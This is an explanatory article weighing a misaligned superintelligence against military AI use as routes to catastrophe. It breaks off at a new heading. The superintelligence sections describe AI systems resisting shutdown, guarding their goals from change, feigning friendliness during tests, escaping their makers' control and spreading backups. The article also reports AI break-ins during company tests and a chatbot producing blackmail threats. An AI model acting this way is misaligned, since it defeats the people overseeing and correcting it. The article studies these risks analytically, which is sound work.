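# Military deployment or a single superintelligent system: which is the likelier route to an AI catastrophe?

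## What the disagreement is about

People who expect artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some expect it from a single AI system that becomes far more capable than any human and escapes human control. Others expect it from armed forces that build ordinary, error-prone AI into their weapons, intelligence work and crisis decisions. A third group thinks each danger increases the other. The argument is decades old, but it became a public quarrel in September 2026.

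On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above one in ten. The public was already nervous because AI systems had broken into outside computers during company tests that summer. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes how politicians quickly reacted, with Senator Bernie Sanders calling for an American and Chinese ban on superintelligent AI and a House bill, the Kill Switch Act, that would make the biggest AI firms build a way to disable their systems quickly. President Trump called the talk of danger a "hoax".

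Almost all of this concerned companies. But on the day Coxon resigned, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the US military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline an instruction. Ten days later, CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had nearly led US forces to attack a Chinese ship. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relayed the story. By the end of the month, Biddle had asked in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) why so few people put the extinction question to the Department of Defense.

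Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, had made a similar-sounding but different complaint, that talk of existential risk lets technology executives avoid dealing with the harms their products already do, including in war. Someone can believe that military AI does terrible harm today without believing that it could kill a large part of humanity, and only the second belief competes with Hubinger's.

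### The two routes

On the superintelligence route, a company or government builds an AI system that is good at AI research. That system helps build a better one, which does the research faster, and the cycle repeats. Eventually, one of these systems has goals its makers did not intend, and nobody can switch it off or contain it. It gains lasting control over the world, and people die because they are in its way or because it has taken what they need to live.

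In the military route, a catastrophe can happen without a superintelligent system. Rival states use AI that is right most of the time, but in a crisis, a false warning or a misidentified target makes events move faster than leaders can check them. A war that no government wanted starts or grows, and people are killed by weapons that already exist, above all nuclear ones.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from the week of Coxon's resignation, also divides the danger in two, with humans either turning powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it. This split is not quite the one in this dispute, because much of the weapons category concerns "bad actors" who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen is a serious worry, but it belongs to neither side here because it involves neither an escaped system nor a military deployment.

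### The terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Journalists often use the word more loosely, and Klare applies it to models that merely match human intelligence. The difference matters to the argument because a system that equals a good scientist is much easier to contain than one that can outthink every institution trying to contain it. The first might lead to the second through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research faster.

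A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for any tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that produced threats of blackmail and hacking against a user, though the threats alone harmed nobody. Misalignment in this broad sense is already familiar, but the superintelligence route requires a misaligned system that can also resist correction.

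If such a system wins, the result is an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Many writers use "loss of control" to mean the same thing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects to this usage because humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, a government that can no longer tell true warnings from false ones during a war has lost control of events, even though no AI has taken over. The phrase can therefore describe either route, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

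### Where armed forces use AI

Military AI is a collection of very different tools, and it helps to sort them into four layers.

Weapons are the most visible part of military deployment. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons are older than the present debate. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke point out that dozens of countries have for years used automatic guns to defend ships against missiles. They also cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

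Targeting and intelligence support is less conspicuous. It usually relies on a *decision-support system*, software that analyses information or proposes actions to a human who decides. That person is formally in charge, but the worry is that *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead them to approve whatever the system produces.

Armed forces use AI to find weaknesses in computer networks, either to repair their own or to break into someone else's. An intrusion can lead to *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows beyond what any side intended. For example, an opponent that finds spying software in its missile-warning network may take it for the first move of an attack.

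The last layer is *nuclear command and control*, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules through which governments order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. AI can matter a great deal here, even if no government ever lets a machine decide on a launch, by helping to interpret the radar and satellite data on which a president has a few minutes to act.

The layers differ widely in how many people they could kill. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause even a million deaths in the near term, given their cost and how many could be made. They saw a significantly higher potential for catastrophe where AI meets nuclear weapons. The conclusion about autonomous weapons dates from 2023, and production costs could fall, but it suggests that the strongest version of the military argument doesn't rest on the "killer robots"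 that get most of the public attention.

### Three questions inside "most plausible"

Asking which route is the most plausible sounds like asking one thing. There are at least three things it could mean.

**Which route is likelier to cause a global catastrophe?** A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large part of humanity, and the answer depends on how large a part. A threshold of 10% of everyone alive means more than 800 million deaths. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke set theirs at one million deaths across several regions of the world. They also cite an older definition, by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which ten million deaths clearly qualify. The Second World War far exceeds both of the lower figures but falls well short of 10%. A low threshold strongly favours the military route because wars that large have happened before.

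**Which route contributes more to existential risk?** An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a loss from which civilisation never recovers. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors slowly rebuilt. This distinction explains how the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Great power conflict*, can treat war as one of the world's most pressing problems while guessing that the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century is between 0.05% and 2%.

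Which route is likelier depends partly on the period considered. The military route could lead to catastrophe sooner, because it needs only technology that is already in service, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. But a takeover by a superintelligent system could still be more likely over a longer period. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-related nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, starting now, and that a takeover is impossible for five years and has a 1% chance in every year after that. Over thirty years, the war has a probability of 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%, and the takeover has 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. The war is more likely over periods of up to about ten years, and the takeover is more likely over longer ones. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still give opposite answers, because one is thinking about the next presidential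 term and the other about their children's lifetimes.

Much of the September quarrel seems to come from people discussing different risks. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, and Biddle about something that had nearly happened the previous spring. Both could be right, because an AI error could start a war before anyone builds a superintelligence, and superintelligence could still account for most of the risk of extinction. The word "doom" adds to the confusion. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

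Some disputes can't be resolved this way. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He and Hubinger really do disagree about the world, unless LeCun puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust considerably above one in ten.

### Causes and risk factors

The third group in the debate builds its whole case on the idea of a *risk factor*, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without itself being the catastrophe. Smoking is the standard example, because fewer people would die of lung cancer if nobody smoked. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea from public health to existential risk, and proposed war between great powers as an important case. To measure a risk factor, one compares the current total risk with the total that would remain if the factor were gone.

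Contributions measured this way can add up to more than the whole. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, ten end in existential catastrophe (the numbers are again made up). In four of them, a misaligned superintelligence takes over in peacetime. In three, AI helps to start a nuclear war and civilisation never recovers. In the remaining three, a government at war rushes an untested system into use, and that system takes over. Preventing superintelligence would avert seven of the ten catastrophes, and preventing the military rivalry would avert six. These add up to thirteen because the last three futures require both superintelligence and military rivalry, so each side can fairly claim them.

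The claim that superintelligence will cause the catastrophe does not contradict the claim that military competition is the most important thing to change. How much the two views differ depends on how many of the possible catastrophes involve both superintelligence and military competition.

### Two traditions

The two sides have different ancestors, which goes some way to explaining why they so often talk past each other.

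The superintelligence argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but later writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky in the early 2000s, warned of the danger. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a wide audience. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world to achieve its goals. He also popularized the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

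Worry about military machines grew out of the Cold War, and out of specific incidents in which the machines were wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. None came, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. The system was nothing like modern AI, but people still tell the story because military AI could create the same situation, in which a machine reports a threat with high confidence and a human has very little time to decide whether to overrule it.

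In the 2010s this concern took the form of a campaign against autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The campaigners wanted a pre-emptive ban but have not got one. The Associated Press reported that another round of negotiations ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc (*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026) adds that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

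For most of this time the two traditions had little to do with each other. In Beard and colleagues' volume, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke write that their own field, the study of catastrophic risk, had paid relatively little attention to military uses of AI and had mostly pictured dangerous systems arising outside defence. This gap is odd, since armed forces paid for much of early AI. In the 1980s the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, set out to spend $1 billion over ten years on achieving full machine intelligence, but it fell short.

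### The questions of fact

Once the definitions are settled, several disagreements about the world remain:

- Does AI in warning, intelligence and command make a crisis likelier to end in nuclear war, or could better information make war less likely?
- What has AI actually done in military service so far, and how often have people caught its mistakes in time?
- Could one AI system, or whoever owns it, pull so far ahead that nobody else could stop it?
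- Would such a system be misaligned, and would its makers find out while they could still act?
- Does military competition make a misaligned superintelligence likelier, and if so, by how much?
- How many people would each route kill, and would the survivors be able to rebuild?

The evidence on the two routes is very uneven. Armed forces have used AI in real wars, and there are decades of records on false alarms and near misses, though governments keep much of this evidence secret. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case for that route has to rest on argument, laboratory tests and the behaviour of weaker systems.

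## The case for a single superintelligent system as the main danger

The argument for the superintelligence route runs through six premises:

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to build better AI.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next, so progress runs away.
3. One system, or the project that controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
4. The system's goals are not ours.
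5. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.
6. Humans lose control of the world for good, and most or all of them die.

The first two steps in the argument come from Good's intelligence explosion, and Bostrom added most of the rest in *Superintelligence*. An argument map of that book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives his conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if an intelligence explosion happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, are more certain. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally.

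*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) models how a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe. It uses a fault tree, the kind of diagram engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. In the model, the catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible through self-improvement, someone builds the "seed" system that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to give the system safe goals fail, the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

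Barrett and Baum attached no probabilities because they thought the values too uncertain, but a made-up example shows how much the values matter. If the six conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 50% each, it would be 0.5⁶, or under 2%. Two people who find every condition believable can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about thirty. The conditions probably aren't independent, though. A system clever enough to defeat containment would also be hard to deter, and links like that make the combined probability higher than simple multiplication suggests.

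### Research that speeds itself up

Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought science would then develop explosively. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge complained that Good never pursued the disturbing part, that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

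Good's argument doesn't establish that AI's ability to improve AI would make progress run away. Each generation of AI does research faster than the last, but the easy discoveries go first, so each new generation also takes more work to design. Suppose every generation works twice as fast as the one before, and the next design takes one and a half times as much work. Each generation then arrives in three quarters of the time the last one took, so the gaps shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7. The total never exceeds 48 months, however many generations there are, which is roughly what people mean by an explosion, though physical limits would end it at some point. But if each new design takes three times as much work, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and progress slows down.

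Which of these would happen depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. The answer does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### How one project gets ahead

Runaway progress doesn't by itself put one system in charge, because everybody's systems might improve together. According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on his book, the leader in some past technology races was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether a lead of that size matters depends on how fast the technology is moving.

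Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always ahead by a factor of about 1.4, and the rival can still compete. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2⁶, or 64. If it doubles every week, the factor is 2²⁶, or about 67 million, and the second project is effectively irrelevant. The premise that one project wins therefore depends heavily on the premise of runaway progress.

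Grace also printed a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and thought this conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump. Grace added that copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity and still not be a single actor, because thousands of owners might be running them for their own purposes.

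A decisive lead results in a takeover only if the actor who has it uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be less restrained than a human group would be. One reader of Grace's post attributed this difference to risk aversion. No sane government would accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, the reader argued, but a system that simply maximises its expected results might.

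### Why its goals would not be ours

Many people first respond that anything so intelligent would understand that killing everyone is wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life sensibly except that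 he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is all the argument requires.

The thesis is only that machines with goals such as counting sand are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that real companies will build systems with the wrong goals because modern AI is "grown, not crafted". *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) describes this process. Developers train a network on several thousand libraries' worth of text until it predicts words well, then condition it to respond correctly in a range of practice situations. This removes the faults that developers can see, but it is less effective for situations unlike the practice ones. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process with evolution, which shaped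 humans to seek out energy-rich food, although humans now make calorie-free sweeteners.

The argument that slightly wrong goals could be lethal rests on *instrumental goals*, which are worth having because they help with almost anything else. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot that exists to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also has reason to acquire computing power, to get money for chess books and tutors, and to keep copies of itself in scattered places in case something destroys the original.

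Bostrom calls the general claim *instrumental convergence*. He adds that a system has reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, because with new goals it would no longer pursue the old ones. For software, he thinks preserving goals matters even more than survival, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

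Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular accounts tend to omit. The reasoning applies to goals that extend some way into the future, so a system that cares only about finishing its present task has much less reason to keep itself running afterward. There are also exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. How worried we should be therefore depends on whether companies build systems that pursue long-range goals. Linch expects them to, because an AI that runs a factory is worth more than one that gives advice about running it, and armies will prefer a drone that makes its own plans to one that waits for a slow human.

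### Why such a system would not need an army

Armed forces don't appear in any of the six premises. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most in a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He called one of these a "superpower" only if the system was substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A system with one of them could use it to get others. For example, a system skilled at AI research could make itself more persuasive.

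In his scenario, the system prepares in secret after the intelligence explosion. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from its makers' control. It then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

A superintelligent system could acquire force in the course of taking over. It could invent weapons, hack into existing ones, pay people, or use a human army. In a comment under Grace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested that a takeover might look from the outside like a third world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them. He was thinking of the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires with a great deal of local help. On this view, a treaty that kept AI out of every army would not remove the danger.

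The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence turns into power easily. Bostrom argues from the rise of humans, whose slightly better brains gave them mastery over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such mastery. He wrote that a superintelligence might stand to us as we stand to mice, but that it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, more intelligent but not its master.

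Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* avoids Davis's objection by arguing that even AI systems only about as capable as people could come to outnumber us and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated. This claim is easier to believe, but the danger it describes comes from a very large number of ordinary systems rather than a single superintelligent one.

Barrett and Baum do not count the loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, because a superintelligence in charge of the world might treat people well. Linch gives two reasons to expect that it would not. It might kill people as a precaution, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, for instance by making the planet much colder so that data centres ran better.

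### Why its holders rank it first

People who accept the argument usually put this danger above every other use of AI, war included, because of what happens after a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve the alignment problem by trial and error, as Adler notes in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pioneers of flight worked this way, jumping off hilltops and sometimes dying until somebody had a plane that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares even want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, though not yet. They worry that the first failure with a superintelligent system could leave no survivors to try again. Results from experiments on weaker systems may not apply to a superintelligent one, because a system too weak to defeat humans has less reason to try.

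War leaves survivors who can recover, and usually opponents who can fight back, as the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler did. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would have no opponents left to form a coalition, so Bostrom expects its control to be permanent. He calls this outcome a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest global level.

The damage also has no obvious limit. Military commanders eventually run out of missiles or achieve their aims, but a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could use every available resource. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy humanity might one day reach could support the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ human lives, all of which a single dominant system with the wrong goals would prevent. Readers who don't count people who may never exist will give that number less weight,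 but they can still care about the eight billion people alive now.

These are all reasons to think that a takeover would be worse than a war, but how likely it is still depends entirely on the premises. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of them. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares writes of the companies racing towards superintelligence: "If they get there, everyone dies." He adds that lesser AI dangers need quite different remedies.

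Others accept the reasoning with less confidence. *Book Review* is sympathetic but would amend the book's title to say that everyone *probably* dies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Soares and Yudkowsky that he was sceptical of extinction but that this might be a failure of his imagination. Lawfare found the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

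### The missing evidence

The most direct objection is that none of this has happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared each step of the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no AI that kept improving itself without human help. Experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people came up with every major new design. He also found no system with strategic awareness of its own, and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. Models invented facts and flattered their users, but he regarded these as ordinary engineering faults. He concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should lower people's estimate of the chance of one.

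Sixty years without an intelligence explosion should lower people's estimates of its likelihood only to the extent that they expected one by now. Suppose an explosion can start only after AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Believers and sceptics would then both predict no explosion before that point, so its absence gives neither side a reason to change their estimate. It does count against anyone who expected an early explosion, including Good, who thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Demanding a past example of lethal misalignment makes even less sense, because nobody would have survived to report it.

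El Louadi's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. His main graph shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated performance from the growth in computing power using a formula that assumes smooth improvement. The line would have been smooth however the systems performed. A second graph compares research spending, which rises from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with annual gains on an exam called MMLU, which shrink from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

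The spending is better evidence. If each advance costs more than the last, research is getting harder, which would make self-improvement stall. But his record ends in November 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 and before leading companies handed AI a growing share of their own research, so his claim that AI showed no autonomous behaviour at all no longer holds up well. The flattery can also count against his argument. Developers wanted helpful answers and got systems that tell people what they like to hear, which is a small, harmless example of training that produced the wrong goal.

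### Checkpoints

A more constructive objection is that, even if superintelligence is possible, it is unclear how it would come to kill everyone. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that humans would have many chances to intervene. AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and mines. A superintelligence that understood this would want to keep us alive, much as we have an interest in preserving the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off and which people would have to build in stages. It could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments decide whether to give it that control.

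Swoboda and colleagues restate this as a formal argument. Before a superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, people must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, grant it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Proponents of this view distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and have little confidence in the later ones. A system far better than humans at planning and persuasion would act without permission. It could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and leave backups of itself around the world before anyone tried to shut it down.

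Parts of this argument skip over practical obstacles. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined a trading AI that took the world's wealth, and another replied that governments would first close the stock markets and make people sign for their shares in person. A system also can't take over a chip factory by hacking alone if the factory needs thousands of human workers. As Richards and colleagues argue, a clever system has a good reason not to kill people while the physical economy depends on them. But it could wait until the economy is automated, which companies are trying hard to do for their own reasons, and it could help them do it.

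Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all, more promising, but they see two problems with it. First, people would have to recognise that the next system was the dangerous one, even though new abilities often surprise developers, who understand little of how their models work inside. Second, every developer would have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. Bostrom also foresaw that small secret projects would be hard to trace, and that officials might fail to notice what was going on if companies and academics resisted the idea that their work was dangerous.

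The formal conclusion is that humans *can* prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies. Steven Pinker's version of the objection is that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one", which is also the policy Yudkowsky and Soares support. The dispute is over whether people will take the opportunities they have to prevent the catastrophe, and listing those opportunities can't settle it.

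Richards and colleagues also argue that intelligence is not what makes one species wipe out another. In the Late Devonian, they write, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is true, but it works against them, because the plants did it without competing for dominance or intending anything, which is close to what Linch means by a side effect.

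### The missing mechanism

Dubber and Lazar complain in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that accounts of losing control are vague. Writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but don't explain how a system with bad goals would do large-scale damage. A government that reads these accounts would not learn what to guard, and might reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs.

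Defenders usually answer with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can't predict which moves will beat him, because he would have to be as good as the program to do so, but he can still be sure he will lose. Likewise, they say, nobody should expect to know in advance how a superintelligence would win.

The chess analogy covers only part of the problem. In chess, both players have the same pieces and know all the rules, and the program has beaten people many times. Outside chess, nobody knows how much a superior mind could achieve without slow experiments, factories and human help, which was Davis's doubt about elephants. Believers have a better answer than the analogy. They want to stop anyone from building the system, and that remedy doesn't require knowing how the system would cause a catastrophe.

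Dubber and Lazar then propose their own mechanism, which doesn't require superintelligence. Software built for cyberwar can copy itself and, unlike a rogue tank, doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. They expect this danger to arrive long before a superintelligent system does.

### One system or many

Until recently, most writers on AI risk assumed that one AI would come to dominate. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) finds this assumption in the classic alignment literature and in *AI 2027*, where one company's AI either takes over or splits the world with its Chinese rival. The alternative is a long period with many different AIs of roughly equal power.

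Only the premise about a decisive strategic advantage strictly requires one system or project to pull ahead. AI can take over AI research at twenty companies at once, and progress can accelerate out of control at all of them. Each company faces the same problem of growing systems whose goals nobody can specify, and having more developers possibly makes the problem worse, since each one is another chance to get it wrong. A system with a goal, such as a robot built to play chess, has reason to resist shutdown whether or not other such systems exist.

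If there were many systems instead of one, some might restrain others. Barrett and Baum call this AI enforcement, and as early as 2007 Omohundro suggested a society of humans and AIs under a shared constitution, in which AIs would do the monitoring because humans would be too slow. Having many systems weakens the claims that there would be no second try and no surviving adversary, because one system's failure would no longer determine the whole outcome.

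Humans could lose even if no single project pulls ahead. The AI systems might coordinate against them, as Cold Takes warns. The systems might also fight each other, in which case, Linch writes, people would matter about as much as bats did in the first Gulf War. Or people might hand over one job after another until nobody needed them to run anything, which other researchers cited by Dubber and Lazar call "gradual disempowerment". Doubting that a single project can pull ahead is therefore a good reason to think a takeover by one system less likely, but a much weaker reason to stop worrying about a takeover by AI.

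## The case for military use of AI as the likelier route

The superintelligence argument depends on a machine that nobody has built. People who worry more about armed forces start from weapons and software that already exist, and their argument has five steps:

1. Weapons that could kill a large part of humanity are already in service.
2. States are giving AI a part in deciding when and how to use force.
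3. Present AI systems make mistakes that their users neither expect nor understand.
4. Rivalry punishes any state that holds back.
5. A catastrophe could therefore happen without any new AI capability.

Biddle made a version of this argument publicly on 28 September. He compared the summer's break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, which is alarming but no sign of malice. Many observers instead saw the break-ins as a sign that computers were acquiring bad intentions. They imagined AI ending humanity with a new bioweapon or by attacking all vital infrastructure at once, but Biddle found the details of both scenarios fuzzy. By contrast, the false report that nearly led US forces to attack a Chinese ship came from a language model under direct human supervision.

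Biddle also writes that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, which is a stretch. China would have had to retaliate, the fighting would have had to turn nuclear, and the nuclear war would have had to kill everyone. The case for the military route requires only that a mistake like this could start a war between two nuclear powers.

### No new capability needed

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the United States and Russia each have thousands of nuclear warheads.

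Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said publicly that they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. That still leaves room for AI in the warning systems that inform those decisions. Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes AI in the nuclear system as a reality "we're hurtling toward, ready or not". Supporters of the military argument can accept the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, because they expect AI to mislead or hurry the humans who start the war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make this case about leaders in a nuclear crisis.

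The fullest scholarly treatment of the third premise is the chapter by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They point out that any AI system is prone to design flaws, unexpected behaviour and deliberate attack, and that many armed forces buy AI without clear safety standards. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example of a fault that users would struggle to see. In a test of foreign-policy choices, some models recommended escalation more readily to the United States, France or Britain than to Russia or China. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But an officer who asked such a system about one crisis would see only a sensible-looking answer, with no sign that it would have advised another country differently.

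More accurate AI might help less than one would hope, because people check reliable machines less. Suppose a system writes a million intelligence reports a year and one in ten is wrong. Analysts know this, so they check every report and catch 99.9% of the 100,000 errors, missing 100. Now suppose the system improves until only one report in 10,000 is wrong, and the analysts stop checking. They miss all 100 errors, so the army is no safer even though the system makes a thousandth as many errors as before. These numbers are invented, and a sensible army would keep checking the reports that could start a war. But the example shows why people worry about automation bias even when the AI is good.

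A government that spends two more years testing a system may face a rival that did not. Governments can also pressure AI companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed ready to force Anthropic to let it use the company's AI however it liked, including to guide autonomous weapons. Armies do not always rush to adopt AI, though. Maas and colleagues expected most military AI to go into logistics and training at first, and noted that embarrassing failures of early systems often make armies less enthusiastic.

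Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, say that the danger from autonomous weapons "requires fewer assumptions" about future technology than the danger from superintelligence, and so is nearer. They are right that it is nearer, but it doesn't follow that it is likelier, because their premises describe conditions under which a catastrophe could happen this year without establishing how often to expect one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many false alarms, so dangerous conditions can last for decades without a disaster. Ranking the military route first also requires believing either that AI substantially raises the yearly chance of a huge war or that a superintelligent takeover is very unlikely.

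### Rejecting superintelligence, or ranking it second

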